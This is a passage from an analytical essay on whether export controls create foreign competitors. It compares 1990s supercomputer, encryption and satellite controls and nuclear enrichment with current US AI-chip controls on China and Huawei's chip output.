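| Date announced or in force | Limit without a licence, civilian buyers | Limit without a licence, military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
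| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Officials doubled the civilian limit about every 15 months to keep up with ordinary computers. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer was fast enough to come under the rules. Buyers could also get around the limit by linking several slower computers. Lewis adds that the limits encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which he ranks third in the world by overall production.

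But the limits were raised mainly because American companies had overtaken them by making faster computers for their lawful customers, not because of foreign rivals. The GAO reported in 1998 that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market for these computers. Of the three Japanese companies that competed with them, two said they had sold nothing to the restricted countries. In this case, a large lawful market made the control outdated without excluded buyers playing any part.

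A later episode looks more like substitution. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 China unveiled a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, with Chinese-designed processors. The ban did not start this work, because Chinese engineers had been developing that line of processors long before 2015. Little more than a year would have been too short to design a processor and build the world's fastest computer around it.

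### Encryption software

For most of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to find one such key in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit keys those companies sold at home would have taken 2^88 times as long to search.

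A foreign competitor needed only a computer and published mathematics to write encryption software. The Australian programmer Eric Young wrote a free implementation of the web's main encryption protocol, and a successor to his code later ran on a large share of the world's web servers. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

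Estimates of the damage varied widely. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had said that nobody could estimate the loss with confidence, but suggested a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year in affected sales. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is a forecast for the whole economy and the second is a minimum for one market, but they do show how little anyone had measured.

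The Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the rules, and from January 2000 companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. Lewis writes that foreign companies had been displacing American ones before the change, and that American companies went on to dominate internet software. If so, a government can undo the damage by relaxing a control early enough. But his account suggests that the 805 foreign products were less of a threat than they seemed, since most of their makers could not keep customers once American companies returned.

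### Communications satellites

In March 1999, after two American satellite makers had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of controlled arms. Exporters then needed State Department approval under the arms rules, known as ITAR, as did any European company re-exporting a satellite with American parts. China kept developing its own rockets. Lewis says that the European Union responded to the rules by subsidising its own component makers, that manufacturers advertised their products as "ITAR-free", and that some small American suppliers left the business.

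China bought too few satellites to support much of a rival industry. The rivals gained from customers in friendly countries who were allowed to buy American satellites but disliked the delay. A control can therefore also create competitors by burdening lawful buyers. This is the part of the precedent most relevant to the AI Diffusion Rule, which Lewis's original essay criticized.

The size of the loss is contested. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, said that the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That comparison starts four years before the rule changed and spans the telecoms crash, when satellite orders collapsed. Buyers also ordered so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts could change market shares substantially.

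A Commerce Department survey published in 2014 gives a much smaller figure. American space companies attributed $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales to export controls from 2009 to 2012, or at most $500 million a year. World revenue from making satellites was more than $10 billion a year, so the reported losses were less than five percentage points of that total. The companies could not count customers who never asked for a quote, and the survey missed the early years, but these omissions are unlikely to explain the gap between five points and 48.

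The rivals also relied more on American parts than their advertising suggested. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for export violations. Some of the parts involved had gone into the "ITAR-free" satellites of the European company Thales Alenia Space, which stopped offering these satellites. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's lighter export rules but kept the ban on sales to China.

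### Who sells AI chips in China

China's excluded demand for AI chips is far larger than its demand for satellites ever was. Nvidia used to supply nearly all of it.

| Period | Nvidia's share of the Chinese market | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 90% to 95% | Blablová and Rahman; Jensen Huang |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein |
| Spring 2025 | 50% | Jensen Huang |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC |

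*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 90% figure and Huang's 50%. Huang's 95% comes from an interview quoted in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports the estimate by the investment research firm Bernstein, which also thinks Nvidia's share could fall to about 8%. The latest figure is from the market researcher IDC, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). These sources don't all measure the same market, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change between any two figures.

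IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% in a year (China Money Network, *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls*, 2026). Huawei shipped 572,000 of the 2.008 million total, up 86% (AdValorem, *1‑Quarter Shift*, 2026). Huawei and the chip businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon together accounted for about 965,000, or 48%. IDC puts chips from other Chinese companies in a separate category, so the full domestic share is somewhat higher. Li had already put the domestic share above half in July (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, 2026).

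Unit counts are a poor measure of computing power. Nvidia's 678,000 chips had the raw power of about 100,000 H100s if all were H20s, or 678,000 H100s if all were H200s. At the average for this year's production, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s, so Huawei may have supplied anywhere from half as much computing power as Nvidia to three times as much. IDC's count is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's annual filing, quoted by Tom's Hardware, in which the company calls itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center market. IDC may be counting older stock, or chips that reached China through other sellers.

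### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Much of that output relied on dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in breach of the controls.

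The memory was foreign too. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The United States announced limits on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between the announcement and that deadline.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory and make only 250,000 to 300,000 of its main chip in 2026, fewer than the year before. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year.

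| Huawei chip | Memory | Estimated output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The earlier forecast was about right on Chinese HBM, but it did not include the possibility that Huawei would design a chip around slower memory and use it for half of its output. That chip, the 950PR, is meant for the stage when a trained model processes a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less data transfer to and from memory. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading models. They may still be right about training, but Huawei found a use for slower memory that suits many customers.

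Those 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. A third of Huawei's chips still depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into two factors, memory supply and chip performance. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so the total gap is nearly 200 times. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips will have raised the performance gap to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times.

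Huawei's chips improve slowly because its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC fits about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with about 90% of TSMC's. SMIC's share of working chips will probably rise with experience, but experience can't make up for the missing machines.

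In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes between 12 million and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025. With that much, China could do without American chips for most purposes while remaining well behind the United States.

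### Where the computing power has gone

Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where they end up. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that about 18% of the world's AI chips have gone to China, but that they provide only about 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, above its average since 2022.

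Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and counts only the leading brands. But even the higher figure of 10% is well below the 26% of Nvidia's revenue that once came from China.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that the three operating buildings at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, hold about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older chips. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use.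 To identify the chips, they worked out which Ascend models Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened.

Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centers in China. It uses roughly 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, and has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

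### Did the controls cause the shift?

Lewis expects chip controls to strengthen Chinese industry, as he thinks the other controls did. There is some evidence for this. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but in 2024 it spent $7.3 billion and was the world's fourth-largest customer. Epoch AI notes that the controls push Chinese AI developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and that these developers find faults Huawei can then fix. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way. Epoch AI calls the effect nascent and says Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

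One objection is that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. The government set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its 2017 plan for AI listed hardware as a weak point, as Blablová and Rahman note. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018, before the United States had restricted either Huawei or AI chips for China. Beijing also protects domestic makers when Washington loosens its rules. AP reports that by the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging Chinese chips. It has also told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware.

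China's domestic chipmakers also cannot meet the demand they already have. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its chips worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will likely be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the training, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

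People disagree partly because they treat the American controls as one policy. The ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei customers, while the bans on selling memory and chipmaking machines to China limit what Huawei can sell them. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. At Cottier and Bye's figure of 0.76 H100-equivalents per chip, that is more than 3.8 million H100-equivalents, over four times the output that Epoch AI now expects. Banning only chip sales would probably have built up Huawei much faster.

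If Washington let Nvidia sell more chips in China, the competition would hardly reduce Huawei's output as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes. It might lower Huawei's prices and leave less money for the next factory, but the Chinese government could make up the difference.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

When the United States loosened its rules on the H20 and H200, Beijing restricted Chinese companies' purchases of the same chips. Sales figures since then mostly reflect Beijing's decisions rather than the buyers' preferences, so they are weak evidence of whether the American ban was what kept those companies on domestic chips. Beijing's reasons are uncertain. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had turned against the H20 partly because they found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. If that is right, American policy did influence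 Beijing, but through a remark in a television interview rather than through the ban.

Researchers could instead compare AI chips with chips that the United States never restricted, such as the simple ones in cars and household appliances. Beijing has subsidised both. If Chinese makers gained market share equally fast in both after October 2022, Beijing's own policy would be enough to explain it. If they gained much faster in AI chips, that would suggest the controls contributed more. Dobkin and colleagues made a similar comparison between American states with and without limits on cold medicine. The comparison would be rougher here, because demand for AI chips has grown much faster than demand for the unrestricted chips.

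Huawei would be a real competitor if buyers who don't answer to Beijing, such as those in Brazil or Indonesia, chose its chips at market prices, but it has few to spare for them. A Chinese developer that trained its models on Huawei's Ascend chips when it could freely buy Nvidia's would also be good evidence of a lasting switch. More than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Li reports that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced ones.

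For now, the most likely explanation is that the controls brought China's switch to domestic AI chips forward by some years. Beijing's plans for the switch predate the controls, so the controls did not start it, but until 2022 Chinese companies were buying nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia and had little reason to stop.

### Nuclear material

Countries that nuclear suppliers turned away also built their own plants. The United States stopped sending fuel for South Africa's research reactor in the 1970s, and South Africa then enriched uranium for the reactor and for six bombs. Pakistan built centrifuges with parts its agents bought in Europe, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

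These governments did not need a large civilian market, because they were willing to pay far more for enrichment than any power company. At $1,000 per SWU, several times the commercial price, the 5,400 SWU needed for one simple bomb would cost $5.4 million, a trivial sum for a state that wants a nuclear weapon. The owner of a large power reactor would pay $146 million a year at that price and would look for another supplier. A plant can therefore meet the needs of a weapons program even if it is too expensive to compete commercially. Pakistan did become a supplier of sorts, since Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, but the network had only a few customers and collapsed after 2003.

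The United States' commercial rivals in uranium enrichment came from allied countries. In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist countries. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants had no capacity left. European governments were already planning their own plants, and they gained customers who doubted American supply. None of the four companies that now dominate the industry is American.

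Controls on fissile material continued after that monopoly ended because the European suppliers joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to refuse much the same buyers. Washington can't expect Huawei to do the same, since Huawei has no reason to apply a rule meant to keep chips out of China.
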